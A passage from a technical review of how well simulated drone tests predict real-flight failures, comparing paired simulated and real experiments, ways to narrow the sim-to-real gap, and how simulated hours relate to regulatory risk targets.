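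Schroder and colleagues describe 100 scenarios with three repeats each, but present these percentages as results from 150 scenarios. Apart from rounding, every percentage matches a whole number of runs out of 150, so they probably come from 150 runs. The hardware row adds up to only 92%, which leaves about 12 runs unexplained. If all 12 were collisions, the collision rate would be 22% instead of 14%.

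Collisions rose from about five runs to 21 on the small computer, too many more to be due to chance, although the simulated world had not changed. Schroder and colleagues traced the extra collisions to the processor, whose four cores were so busy that the planner sometimes finished a new route too late to avoid a newly detected obstacle. Poor landings became rarer, perhaps partly because some drones crashed before attempting to land.

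The team flew only Version 3 outdoors, on a small quadcopter and in simpler scenarios that fit the available airspace. The team judged the older versions too dangerous to fly near trees and water, so it is unknown whether the ranking of the three versions holds in real flight. The simulated success rate can't substitute for the missing real-flight rate because the real missions were easier.

The outdoor flights exposed faults that the simulator had not. The worst was GPS drift, probably due to bad weather, which occurred even though the receiver's quality figures looked acceptable. The software places each obstacle on its map by adding the measured distance to the drone's estimated position. When that estimate shifts by two metres, a tree already on the map appears a second time, two metres away. These phantom obstacles sometimes blocked every route. AirSim's simple GPS model was unlikely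 to reveal this problem. Poor readings from the autopilot board's motion sensors also disrupted the position estimate until the team bought a better board. The companion computer had a heavier load than in the hardware tests because it was now handling live camera feeds.

The real drone landed 60 centimetres from the marker on average, compared with 25 in both kinds of simulated test. Jiang and colleagues, from the same university, report much smaller errors for what appears to be the same system: about 5 centimetres in hardware-in-the-loop tests, 5 in a warehouse with the drone on a safety line, and 15 on an outdoor field. Neither publication gives the number of real flights, and the smaller errors may come from a later, better-tuned version. Still, in both publications the outdoor error was two to three times the hardware-in-the-loop error.

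In Jiang and colleagues' real flights in a warehouse, the marker sometimes vanished from view and suddenly reappeared. This exposed weak recovery logic, so the team made the drone hover and search. On the field, gusts pushed the drone sideways during the last part of the descent, and changing light and patchy GPS made marker detection less reliable. The team then strengthened the stabilisation and retuned the detection software.

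### Six simulated failures repeated with a real hexacopter

The Macquarie flights reveal new faults but don't test whether particular simulated failures recur. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. They froze a January 2024 copy of Drone Response, their group's search-and-rescue software, looked for failures in simulation, and then flew the same unrepaired copy on a real six-propeller drone. The autopilot was the same version of PX4 in both settings.

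SaFUZZ is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. It varies the commands from the pilot or a safety feature, their timing, and conditions such as GPS noise. In 248 hours, SaFUZZ ran 11,160 flights in the Gazebo simulator, and 77 failed. The researchers grouped the failures into 11 faults. Three were mistakes in the test oracle, which did not account for PX4 treating several different commands as the same flight mode. One was a fault in PX4 itself, and the other seven arose when the drone switched from one flight mode to another.

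One of the seven shows how little realism a simulator can need to expose such a fault. At take-off, the autopilot begins in a mode that only keeps the drone level, then changes to one in which the companion computer steers. When a simulated pilot asked for control within the first second, the drone ignored the request in all 20 runs. Between one and five seconds it ignored 65% of requests, and after five seconds it ignored none. Requests failed until the mode changed and worked afterwards. A simulator has to get the order of events right to expose this fault, but its drag, shadows and colours can be badly wrong.

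The team tested six of the seven faults in real flights. It left out one that depended on GPS interference, because testers can't control the positions of the satellites. It also left out the PX4 fault, because reproducing it could have crashed the drone.

| Failure in simulation | Real flight |
|---|---|
| Ignored a command to land while hovering | Recurred: the drone began to land, then flew on to its next waypoint |
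| Ignored the pilot's request for control during take-off | Recurred |
| Switched rapidly between landing and autonomous flight | Recurred: the pilot had to intervene to save the drone |
| Ignored a command to return home during take-off | Recurred |
| Ignored the pilot while returning home after crossing a geofence | Did not recur |
| Ignored the pilot after a geofence warning | Did not recur: the drone responded at once |

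Four of the six simulated failures recurred in real flight (67%), but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 30% to 90%, so most of the simulator's failures could be false alarms, or nearly all could be real. Chambers and colleagues also report only one outcome for each fault. If a fault appears in 65% of real flights, there is a 35% chance that it won't appear in a given flight, so an apparent false alarm might occur on the next attempt.

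Both faults that did not recur involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a warning or a return home when the drone crosses it. Chambers and colleagues conclude that Gazebo's simulated geofence is unrealistic. That is plausible, but a third fault from the geofence tests, rapid mode switching, did recur. If chance alone had determined which two of the six faults failed to recur, there would be a one-in-five probability that both came from the three geofence tests.

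The real geofence reacted inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected. A single field test can therefore show that a simulated failure, the drone ignoring its pilot, was a false alarm, and also give the first sign of a problem with the geofence.

Real flights also missed faults. In the 18 months after the team froze the code, the developers of Drone Response ran thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, but found only one of the seven faults. For example, a pilot who rarely asks for control in the first seconds of take-off is unlikely to discover that the drone ignores the request.

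### What this implies for cameras and Unreal

The two-thirds figure is weak evidence of how often failures that begin with a camera image in Unreal recur in real flight. The SaFUZZ faults are in the rules for which commands the software accepts in each mode, and those rules are the same in Gazebo and on the drone. A camera failure recurs only if the real scene misleads the detector in the same way as the rendered one. The share of camera failures that recur could be higher or lower than two-thirds, and no drone test described here has measured it on a useful number of pairs.

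The nearest evidence from AirSim is the GARL field check, in which Liang and colleagues staged similar situations instead of repeating particular flights.

*Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024) compares how drones failed when flying towards visual targets in a plainer simulator, in a scene reconstructed from photographs by a method called Gaussian splatting, and in reality. Losing sight of the target during the approach was a common failure in all three. Turning the wrong way after a successful approach was common only in the reconstructed scene and in real flight, so a tester using only the plainer simulator could have missed that problem.

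A fair comparison between simulated and real flights needs the same pass/fail rule as well as the same route, but even here the rule differed. A real drone failed if it barely moved for more than 20 seconds during the approach, while a simulated one failed if it took more than twice the average time for the manoeuvre. If the average is six seconds, a simulated drone that stalls and takes 15 seconds fails, but a real drone that does the same passes.

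### A take-off fault that never appeared in simulation

Before SaFUZZ, the same research group dealt for several months with a fault that stopped its drones from taking off properly. Chambers and colleagues report in *HIFuzz* that the fault occurred in about one in seven real take-offs and never in the simulator.

The simulator clearly missed this failure, and chance can't plausibly explain why. If the fault had been equally common in simulation, the probability of it never occurring in 20 take-offs would be (6/7)²⁰, or less than 5%. Something that caused the fault on the real drone must have been absent from the simulator or much rarer there.

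The researchers cite the fault as an example of why real tests are essential, just after noting that race conditions may appear only in real flight. A race condition is a fault whose outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. A program might, for instance, send the take-off command before the autopilot has confirmed that the motors are ready. The confirmation may always arrive in time on a fast desktop computer, but a busy processor or a slow radio link may occasionally delay it on the drone. The researchers don't say whether a race condition caused the fault, and they don't publish the number of take-offs in simulation or in real flight.

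Repairs to an intermittent fault are also hard to confirm. If the fault makes one take-off in seven fail, five take-offs in a row would still succeed 46% of the time after a change that does nothing. The engineer needs about 20 take-offs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate has fallen below one in seven.

A different incident shows that a simulator can miss a failure because nobody ran the right scenario. In spring 2023 one of the group's drones crossed a geofence for which the pilot had set no response, and it changed to a mode that doesn't hold position. The pilot had left the throttle slightly too high, and the drone climbed to 734 feet (224 metres), far above the legal limit of 400 feet. Only after this incident did the group build simulated tests around it. In one test, a person with a real handheld controller switched the simulated drone to the same mode, and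 it climbed to 377 metres and ended up more than 550 metres away. The simulator was already able to produce this type of failure, so more realistic physics would not have helped the group find it sooner.

### Integration or physics

Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *aerial-autonomy-stack* that engineers underestimate faults of this kind. Research on the sim-to-real gap for drones has concentrated on aerodynamics, such as drag, ground effect and downwash. They contend that the gap also comes from poor integration, because systems lose performance and information where separately developed software and hardware meet.

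The best support for this comes from Macquarie. Collisions became about four times as common when the landing software moved from a desktop to the Jetson Nano, even though the physics, city and images still came from the same simulator. Better modelling of drag or lighting would not have predicted that increase. The octorotor flights by Coursey and colleagues also support this, since only the real autopilot turned the drone towards each waypoint. The take-off fault is probably another example, although its cause is unpublished.

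In the Macquarie landings, however, the slower computer made no difference to accuracy. The average landing error was 25 centimetres on both the desktop and the Jetson Nano. It grew to 60 centimetres only outdoors, which Schroder and colleagues attribute to GPS and wind. Late planning caused the extra collisions, so whether planning delays or physical conditions matter more depends on whether the concern is collisions or landing accuracy.

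"Integration" is also an imprecise term. A processor that is too slow would cause collisions even if every interface worked perfectly. The two false alarms in the SaFUZZ flights seem to come from an unrealistic safety function, not from aerodynamics or a faulty connection between parts. Panerati and colleagues offer their argument as the reasoning for a design and do not measure how much of the gap each cause accounts for.

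Their remedy is to build the drone's onboard software from one recipe for both Gazebo and real flight, and to pass simulated video through the same decoding steps as video from a real camera. This removes some differences between the two settings, but the detector still runs through one program on a desktop graphics card and another on the drone's Jetson computer, so the same source code can produce different results from the same image. Jiang and colleagues found that converting their own detector for a Jetson made it slightly less accurate until they retuned it.

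A team could separate the causes by flying the same scenarios in software-in-the-loop simulation, in hardware-in-the-loop simulation and on a real drone. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the onboard computer and its timing, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the air, the real sensors and everything else outdoors. Macquarie came close to doing this, but simplified the real missions and published no success rate for them.

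*Computing on the Fly* (2026) argues that researchers need to learn which discrepancies between simulated and real flight affect safety and which affect only performance. An extra 35 centimetres of landing error is harmless in the middle of a lawn but could be disastrous on a narrow balcony, while a route computed too late to avoid a collision is dangerous in either place.

### Comparing the flight logs

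Two flights can both pass even if the drone takes completely different routes, so some researchers compare the recorded tracks instead of the pass or fail results, as Shah and colleagues did for AirSim in 2017.

In *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023) tried to reproduce one real flight in Gazebo from its log. A quadcopter with PX4's obstacle avoidance took off in an empty car park, flew round a cargo container to a point about 20 metres away, and landed. Their search tool, Surrealist, placed a box in the simulated car park and flew the mission repeatedly, moving, turning and resizing the box to bring the simulated track closer to the real one.

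The comparison has to allow for flights of different lengths and speeds. The tool uses dynamic time warping, which pairs up the points of two tracks in order and lets one track wait while the other advances. If s_i and t_j are points on the two tracks and d is the distance between them, the lowest total cost up to that pair is

D(i, j) = d(s_i, t_j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

The three terms in the brackets correspond to advancing along one track, the other, or both. The final total is small if the tracks have nearly the same shape, even if one drone flew more slowly.

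Surrealist ran ten searches from each of two starting positions of the box. The final totals, which measure the difference between the simulated and real tracks, averaged 63 and 59. Repeated simulations of the same scenario differed from one another by about as much, 58.5 on average. The average Fréchet distance, the largest gap between the tracks when both are followed in order, was 1.14 metres from one starting position and 1.05 metres from the other.

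The tracks agree closely because the tool adjusted the scene until they matched. The real container was 2.5 metres high and 12 metres long, but in the best run the search began with a three-metre cube and raised its height by 2.8 metres, to nearly 6 metres. The match therefore doesn't show that the simulator is accurate, since the wrong obstacle may be making up for some other error. A stricter test would place a box of the container's measured size at its measured position in Gazebo and measure how far the simulated drone strayed from the real track.

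The pair also contains no failure, since the real drone flew around the container safely. For their crash tests, Khatiri and colleagues started from a different flight, which was itself simulated, and added a second building. The drone crashed in about a quarter of the simulations and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in most of them. The researchers did not repeat these flights with a real drone.

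Logs are most useful when testers check intermediate values as well as the final outcome, which *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) recommends doing in real tests. In a landing test, these values could include the estimated position, the distance to the marker and the planning time. If planning took 20 milliseconds in simulation and 400 in the real flight, the difference is worth investigating even though both drones landed.

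### Other paired tests

*FlightDiffusion* (2025) has the largest set of flights repeated in both simulation and reality. Its drone plans a path from a camera image and a written instruction. The drone flew nine manoeuvres, including tunnels, obstacle avoidance and landings, 20 times each in the Gazebo simulator and 20 times in reality. It succeeded in 62.8% of the simulated flights and 61.7% of the real ones.

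The paper's claim that simulated and real success are statistically equivalent is too strong. Its test found no significant difference, but with only nine manoeuvres it could easily have missed a real difference. The published test statistic implies that the true average in simulation could be from about 7 points lower than in reality to about 9 points higher. It also implies that simulated and real success typically differed by around 10 points for a single manoeuvre, but the simulated figure was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so the errors cancelled in the average. A developer who cares about one manoeuvre, such as landing, therefore can't rely on the average across all nine.

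*Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021) reports that some combinations of autopilot settings made a simulated drone leave its route or get stuck in one small area, even though the software accepts them as valid. When the researchers loaded such settings into a real drone, it left its planned path in one test and kept switching between hovering and landing, without landing, in the other. As with SaFUZZ, the fault lay in software and settings that the simulated and real drones share.

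Paired flights can also test whether the system that does better in simulation does better in reality. In *ClearNav* (2026), a new obstacle-avoidance network succeeded in 97.1% of simulated flights and the baseline in 90.3%. The new network also did better in the only real scenario the baseline faced. It reached its goal, while the baseline, despite its high success rate in simulation, flew too wide and grazed or hit the safety nets.

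| Test | Simulator | Type of failure | Matched evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaFUZZ, Chambers and colleagues | Gazebo | Control logic | 6 simulated failures | 4 recurred |
| HIFuzz, Chambers and colleagues | Not named for this fault | Take-off | 1 real fault, take-offs not counted | Never appeared in simulation |
| GARL, Liang and colleagues | AirSim | Marker landing | 4 types of failure, attempts not counted | Similar faults in all 4 |
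| *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* | Not named here | Autopilot settings | 2 types of failure | Similar behaviour in both |
| *FlightDiffusion* | Gazebo | Failed manoeuvres | 9 manoeuvres, 20 flights each per setting | 62.8% and 61.7% success |
| *ClearNav* | Its own | Obstacle avoidance | 2 systems, 1 real scenario | Same order |
| Surrealist, Khatiri and colleagues | Gazebo | None: both flights passed | 1 real flight | Tracks about 1.1 m apart, after fitting |
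| Coursey and colleagues | Python simulator | Straying off course in wind | 2 routes, 5 real flights | Real drone strayed 2.4 times as far |

The rows count different things, so a total of the last column would be misleading. Faults in logic and settings recurred most reliably, as expected when the simulated and real drones run the same code. The evidence is weakest for the failures that photorealistic simulators are designed to find, and only the GARL row comes from AirSim.

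To estimate how many failures its simulator misses, a team must fly a random sample of the missions that its drone passed in simulation, and none of these teams did. The sample need not be very large. If 60 randomly chosen missions all went safely in real flight, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the missions passed in simulation would fail in real flight. A single crash among the 60 would raise that limit to nearly 8%.

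## Methods that narrow the gap

When simulated and real flights disagree, developers can correct the simulator or train the drone's software to tolerate the difference. Either can make real flights safer, but only correcting the simulator improves its predictions of which flights will fail. Most published gains come from teams that train neural networks to fly drones, and those teams usually measured how well the drones flew, not how accurately the simulator predicted their performance.

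### Fitting the flight model to a real drone

A flight model needs the mass, inertia, thrust, drag and delays of one particular drone. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, describe how they measured most of these for two small quadrotors. They weighed each drone, measured its arms, and calculated its inertia to within 10% from a computer model that gives every component its real material and weight. On a test stand, they raised the throttle in steps from zero to full and fitted a curve to the thrust of one motor, where Ω is its speed in radians per second:

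thrust in newtons = 4.04 × 10⁻⁷ · Ω² + 2.56 × 10⁻⁵ · Ω − 0.0262

In tests with sudden jumps between 5% and 95% throttle, the motor completed about 63% of each change in speed within 35 milliseconds.

Fitted values still need to be checked against each other. At the listed top speed of 4,200 radians per second, the fitted curve gives a thrust of 7.2 newtons, but the listed maximum is 5.12 newtons. The motor probably can't reach that speed with a propeller attached. A simulator that limited only the speed would give the drone about 40% too much thrust, perhaps enough to recover from a gust that would crash the real one.

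The team also matched the simulated drone's delay to the real one's. They commanded the same sudden rotation on both, then added delay to the simulation and adjusted its controller until the two responses matched. The delay was about 90 milliseconds when a computer on the ground steered the drone by radio, and under 30 milliseconds when the computer was on board. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 90 centimetres in 90 milliseconds.

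After the fit, the simulated and real responses nearly matched, and networks trained in the simulator flew the real drone without further adjustment. Sun and colleagues don't report flights by networks trained without the fit, so the size of the gain is unknown. The fit applies only to the drone they measured, so a new propeller or a heavy parcel would require new measurements.

Some of these measurements need more care than others. In *AirGym*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in a training platform built on the simulator Isaac Gym and unrelated to AirSim. They trained a network to hover at 1.5 metres, then changed one property of the simulated drone at a time and gave it a brief twist. With 25% more inertia, slower motors, weaker turning forces or a 20-millisecond delay, the drone tilted by 5 to 6 degrees but kept its height to within a millimetre. A 20% error in the hover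 throttle, the setting at which thrust equals weight, left it 64 centimetres too low or 43 too high. Each result comes from three simulated runs of a hover, and a delay that is harmless in a hover could still cause a crash in a fast turn.

Even a well-fitted formula leaves some error, for instance from propellers that disturb one another's air. Developers can train a network to predict that error from flight logs. At each instant they subtract the acceleration that the formula predicts from the one the drone measured, and the network learns the difference r:

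a = a_formula(x, u) + r(x, u)

Here x is the drone's motion and u its motor commands. Sun and colleagues cite a model of this kind, NeuroBEM (2021), but rely only on measured values. A learned correction is supported only for the conditions covered by its logs. If every logged flight stayed below 5 metres per second, the network still returns a number at 15, but no data support it. The network may also learn the effects of wind on the day of the recording as if they were properties of the drone.

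### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's physics and appearance at random, so that a system trained in it tolerates the differences between simulated and real flight. Before or during each training flight, the program draws new values for properties such as the drone's weight, delay or image brightness. The developer has to choose the ranges but doesn't need to know the exact real values.

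Huang and colleagues trained networks to follow a figure-of-eight path, with and without random pushes and timing errors. They then flew a real quadrotor outdoors in a moderate breeze.

| Speed | Relative tracking error, without → with randomisation | Success rate, without → with randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 0.073 → 0.043 | 0.3 → 0.6 |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.11 → 0.082 | 0.2 → 0.5 |

The error fell by 41% at the lower speed and 25% at the higher one. These figures exclude the gradual drift in the drone's estimate of its position, so the drone may have strayed further than they show. The paper reports the success rates but not the number of flights. If each rate came from 10 flights, there were 5 successes in 20 without randomisation and 11 in 20 with it, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 10. The improvement is plausible, but even with randomisation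 the drone failed on 40% to 50% of its flights in a moderate breeze.

Choosing the ranges is difficult because the real drone will meet conditions the network never trained on if they are too narrow, but widening them too far lengthens training and may make the network so cautious that it flies badly everywhere. Sun and colleagues varied starting positions, obstacles and landing platforms, but not the drone's physical properties, because they had measured those.

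*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, attributes the poor results of some earlier racing networks to excessive randomisation. In 10 simulated trials on each of three tracks, one earlier method completed 30% to 40% of its laps, while the group's own completed 100%. But the new network also earned a reward for keeping away from obstacles and started training on easier courses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomisation.

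A network may not tolerate changes in anything the developer forgot to vary during training. In 6,000 simulated AirGym trials, networks trained to dodge balls avoided cubes 72.9% of the time, but networks trained to dodge cubes avoided balls only 25.0% of the time. The balls and cubes also flew at different speeds during training, so shape may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Why a more robust drone doesn't make a better simulator

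Let ξ stand for everything the simulator randomises, p(ξ) for how often it draws each combination, and S(ξ) for the drone's chance of success under that combination. Training raises the average success rate in simulation:

average success = Σ p(ξ) · S(ξ)

The real drone flies under conditions ξ*, where its success rate is S(ξ*). Randomisation works because training on random draws that cover similar conditions probably raises S(ξ*) too. But the simulator contains no new information about ξ*.

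Suppose a drone succeeds on 99% of simulated flights when the hover-throttle error is below 10%, and on 60% when it is larger. If the simulator draws small and large errors equally often, the average success rate is about 80%. But a particular real drone has either a small error or a large one, so its success rate is 99% or 60%, not 80%.

In the AirGym flights at 1.6 metres per second, randomisation cut real failures from 70% to 40% by changing the network. The simulator would predict a different drone's real performance no better than before. Randomised training can even make a test less informative, because a network trained on the same kinds of random push that the test contains will pass more simulated flights whether or not it has improved outdoors.

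Random variation is still useful in testing. A tester can fly the finished drone in simulation under many combinations of conditions and look for the property that separates passes from failures. If nearly all the crashes occur with delays above 60 milliseconds, the next step is to measure the delay on the real drone. Fitting complements randomisation by narrowing the range of conditions that the test has to cover.

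### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

Instead of having artists build a street, developers can film a real one and reconstruct it by Gaussian splatting. The method represents a scene as a large number of soft, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a size and orientation, an opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. Its density at a point x is

G(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

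where μ is its centre and the matrix Σ sets its shape. Software first works out where the camera was for each photograph. It then draws the blobs from those positions, compares the result with the photographs, and adjusts the blobs until the images match.

To colour a pixel, the program sorts the blobs along the line of sight and blends them from front to back:

C = Σ c_i · α_i · (1 − α_1) · … · (1 − α_(i−1))

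Here c_i is the colour of blob i and α_i is its opacity at that pixel. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, the first supplies 60% of the colour, the second supplies 20% (0.4 × 0.5), and whatever lies behind them supplies the remaining 20%.

For the simulator *Crazyflow* (2026), 10 minutes of phone video was enough to reconstruct a room, and the whole process from filming to flight took under an hour and a half. The network trained on several reconstructions of the same room, which makes it less likely to depend on the flaws of any one.

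Blobs have no solid surface, so the simulator needs something else to detect collisions. In *GaussFly*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew the images from blobs but extracted a separate mesh for collisions in the simulator Isaac Sim. When they left out the rules that keep the blobs aligned with flat surfaces, collisions increased. A scene can therefore look right but have walls slightly out of place. As with photogrammetry, thin wires will probably be missing.

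Their results also measure how much of the gap remains. They trained the steering network in a reconstruction of one room, then flew a small real drone 20 times in that room and 20 times in another. The drone came within half a metre of the goal, which counted as success, on 80% of flights in the first room and 65% in the second. In a reconstruction of the second room, the simulated drone succeeded 88.5% of the time by the same standard. The 95% interval for the real 65% runs from 43% to 82%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some real obstacles and textures differed from the simulated ones, and a motion-capture system supplied the real drone's position.

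Gaussian splatting also shares photogrammetry's problem with fixed shadows, because the colour of each blob combines the surface's own colour with the light that fell on it during filming. Lv, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting*, separately stored the colour of each surface, the light over the whole scene and the amount of light that nearby objects block. They could then change the direction, strength and colour of the light without moving the trees.

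Researchers reconstructed ten patches of forest and trained a network to steer by an ordinary colour camera, with no depth sensor. A real drone then flew through forest at up to 10 metres per second.

| Real light | Trained with fixed lighting | Trained with varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overcast | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Twilight | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Over all 30 flights, successes rose from 18 to 26, with most of the gain at twilight. A difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 25.

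Developers can also edit the layout of a reconstructed scene. *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting* (Miao, Yuceel et al., 2025) moved the gates of a reconstructed race course and concentrated training on the layouts where the network did worst. In 30 real trials, the drone passed 69 of 70 gates, including a moving one.

The biggest limit for safety tests is coverage. A reconstruction is accurate only near the viewpoints in the video, so footage taken at head height gives little information about how a street looks from 50 metres up. The reconstruction also contains no wind, and testers must add any moving traffic separately.

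### Flying a real drone among simulated obstacles

In a mixed-reality test, a real drone flies in an empty room while its software receives images of virtual obstacles. In the E2E-Fly system, motion-capture cameras track the drone's position, and a simulator called VisFly renders what the drone's camera would see from that position in a virtual scene, 30 times a second. A neural network uses these images to steer the drone. Sun and colleagues call this hardware-in-the-loop simulation, though the usual test of that kind runs an autopilot board on a desk, without a flying drone.

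The forces, motors and delays are therefore real, but hitting a virtual wall doesn't damage the drone. In the racing study, Sun and colleagues first flew three courses with virtual obstacles at over 10 metres per second, then placed real obstacles on the courses and limited the speed to 8 metres per second. The drone completed every lap in both settings. Laps with real obstacles took 16% to 23% longer, at least partly because of the lower speed limit. Each course had only three trials with real obstacles, and nine successes out of nine don't rule out a failure rate of up to 28%.

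Mixed reality helps locate the cause of a failure. If a drone passes in pure simulation but hits virtual obstacles in the room, the flight model or the delays are probably at fault. If it fails only when the obstacles are real, the camera is more likely the cause, because the virtual images lack many of the sensor faults described earlier. Virtual walls also don't disturb the air as real ones do. The room has to be as large as the course, which rules out most city streets. At 10 metres per second, a drone moves 33 centimetres between images.

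### A second simulator as a check

A network can learn to exploit a quirk of the simulator it trained in. To catch this, Sun and colleagues train each network in VisFly, then test it in a second simulator, AirSim, before a real flight, using an interface that accepts the same commands. If the network flies well in VisFly but crashes in AirSim, it may depend on something peculiar to VisFly, and the team learns this without damaging a drone.

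They don't publish how many networks passed or failed in AirSim, so readers can't tell how many bad ones this check caught. A pass in both simulators is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because two programs written by different people can omit the same things. If neither models gusts at street corners, a drone that can't handle them can pass in both. Developers learn most from a second simulator that models something the first leaves out.

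### Which tasks need realistic images

In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained a drone's network without drawing any images. Their 56-gram drone carries an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. These changes occur mostly where edges move across the image, so the simulator stores only points along the edges of objects and calculates how those points move.

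This is enough to avoid obstacles because nearby ones stand out by their motion in the image, whatever their colour. For example, with the 400-pixel focal length used earlier, a pole 4 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right appears 100 pixels from the centre of the image. If the drone flies forward at 2 metres per second, the pole shifts by about one pixel in 20 milliseconds. A pole twice as far ahead, and just as far to the right, shifts by only a quarter of a pixel.

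The simulator produces an observation in 17 microseconds, compared with 6.9 milliseconds for a rendered one. Training took 34 minutes. The team matched five of the simulator's settings to a 10-second recording from the real camera, so the method still depends on fitting a model to real data. The real drone reached its goal in 5 of 5 flights among poles and boxes, 5 of 6 in a course with plants and screens, and 4 of 6 in a tighter arena, where both crashes happened in dense clutter. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 17 flights, or 82%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%.

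Ou and colleagues also tested the network in Isaac Sim, which does render the scene. Each figure below comes from 30 simulated flights through the same set of layouts.

| Steering method | Plain surfaces | Richly textured surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on exact depth | 100% | 97% |
| Network trained on edges, without images | 83% | 70% |
| Network trained on rendered images for one day | 40% | 53% |
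| Hand-written rule | 13% | 17% |

The network trained on rendered images did worse because rendering was slow. It completed about 195,000 training steps in a full day, while the network trained on edges completed 40 million in 34 minutes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that realistic images are worse to learn from. Wall texture, which the edge simulator leaves out, caused four failures in 30 flights for the event-camera network and only one for the depth network. Ou and colleagues add that the order of the results in simulation predicted their order in real flight, but the results in the real arenas differ by only one or two crashes.

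The forest flights by Lv and colleagues are good evidence that a network flying with a colour camera needs to train with realistic variation in light. Both networks in the comparison trained in photorealistic reconstructions, and only the lighting differed. Lv and colleagues also argue that scenes made by artists look too clean and repetitive for a network to learn real forests from, but they didn't fly a network trained in an ordinary AirSim forest for comparison.

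How much realism a simulator needs depends on which sensor data the drone's software uses. If the drone steers by depth, the simulator needs walls in the right places and believable depth errors. The racing networks trained among plain geometric shapes, with random noise added to the inverse of each distance. This makes errors grow with the square of the distance, as they do in a real stereo camera. For a forest flight, Huang and colleagues discarded all depth readings beyond 4.5 metres, both in AirGym and on the real drone, because distant readings were unreliable. This left three seconds to react at 1.5 metres per second, but would leave less than half a second at 10 metres per second.

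A drone that judges distance from colour images alone relies heavily on texture and shadow, and a drone that has to recognise something must identify it by its appearance. An edge simulator could not have revealed that GPT-5-nano rejects good roofs because of their tiles, or that a landing system mistakes a person in a black hoodie for its marker.

Testing also needs more realism than training. Ou and colleagues could train their network without images, but they had to test it in a rendered hall to discover that texture made it perform worse.

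### Which differences matter for safety

No simulator will match reality in every respect, so developers have to choose which discrepancies to correct. *Computing on the Fly*, a July 2026 report from a workshop of 47 experts, calls for separating discrepancies that affect safety from those that affect performance. It lists turbulence, motor delays, sensor noise, lighting, surface materials and reflected GPS signals as common causes of failed transfer from simulation to real flight, but doesn't rank them.

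One way to rank them is to compare the effect of each error with the room the drone has left. If a drone passes an obstacle at distance m, must stay at least m₀ away, and loses k metres of clearance for each unit of an error Δξ, the error matters for safety when

k · Δξ > m − m₀

The AirGym hover test gives a rough value of k for one error. A hover throttle 20% too low made the drone sink 64 centimetres, or about 3 centimetres per percentage point. Ten metres above a field, that drop would reduce accuracy, but in the forest test by Huang and colleagues, where the drone flew about half a metre above the ground, it would cause a crash. A single ranking for all drones and missions would therefore be misleading.

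Changing one property at a time is a sensible start, but it misses failures caused by combinations. A drone may tolerate a 50-millisecond delay or a strong gust but crash when both occur. Testers also can't vary an effect that the simulator doesn't contain. For effects missing from the simulator, *Computing on the Fly* recommends tests that combine simulation with real sensors, autopilots and radios, and shared recordings of real failures such as motor vibration, GPS jamming and bad weather. It sets a target of more than 1,000 hours of such recordings by 2028.

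## From simulated flights to estimates of real risk

Regulators express acceptable risk as very low rates of accidents per flight hour. For many of the riskier drone flights, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The drone's operator carries out the assessment, and the responsible aviation authority evaluates it before authorising the flights. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives SORA's targets as fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, where pilots mostly keep themselves apart, fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours. Where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, the collision target is fewer than one per billion flight hours.

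### Three million hours without a failure

If a drone has λ serious failures per flight hour, and they occur independently, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ once that chance has fallen to 5%, which takes

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Showing that a drone fails no more than once per million hours takes about three million flight hours with no failures. One drone flying non-stop would need 342 years, and 100 drones flying eight hours a day would need about ten. A single failure raises the total to 4.7 million hours. A major software update could restart the count, because the earlier hours were flown with different software.

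Most crashes kill nobody, so the acceptable crash rate is higher than the acceptable death rate. If one crash in 100 would kill someone on the ground, a limit of one death per million flight hours allows 100 crashes in that time, and about 30,000 hours without a crash are enough to show that a drone meets it. SORA uses the same reasoning. It assigns each operation one of six levels based on risk, and each level has a maximum rate at which the operator may lose control of the drone. For designs at the highest level, EASA sets a threshold of 10⁻⁸ for catastrophic failures. If that is a rate per flight hour, showing it by flying would take 300 million hours, so most of the evidence has to come from analysing the design.

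### Why simulated hours can't be added to real ones

A thousand computers running in real time could fly three million simulated hours in about four months. Suppose a team does this without a failure and also flies 10,000 real hours without one. The real failure rate has two parts:

λ = λ_modelled + λ_omitted

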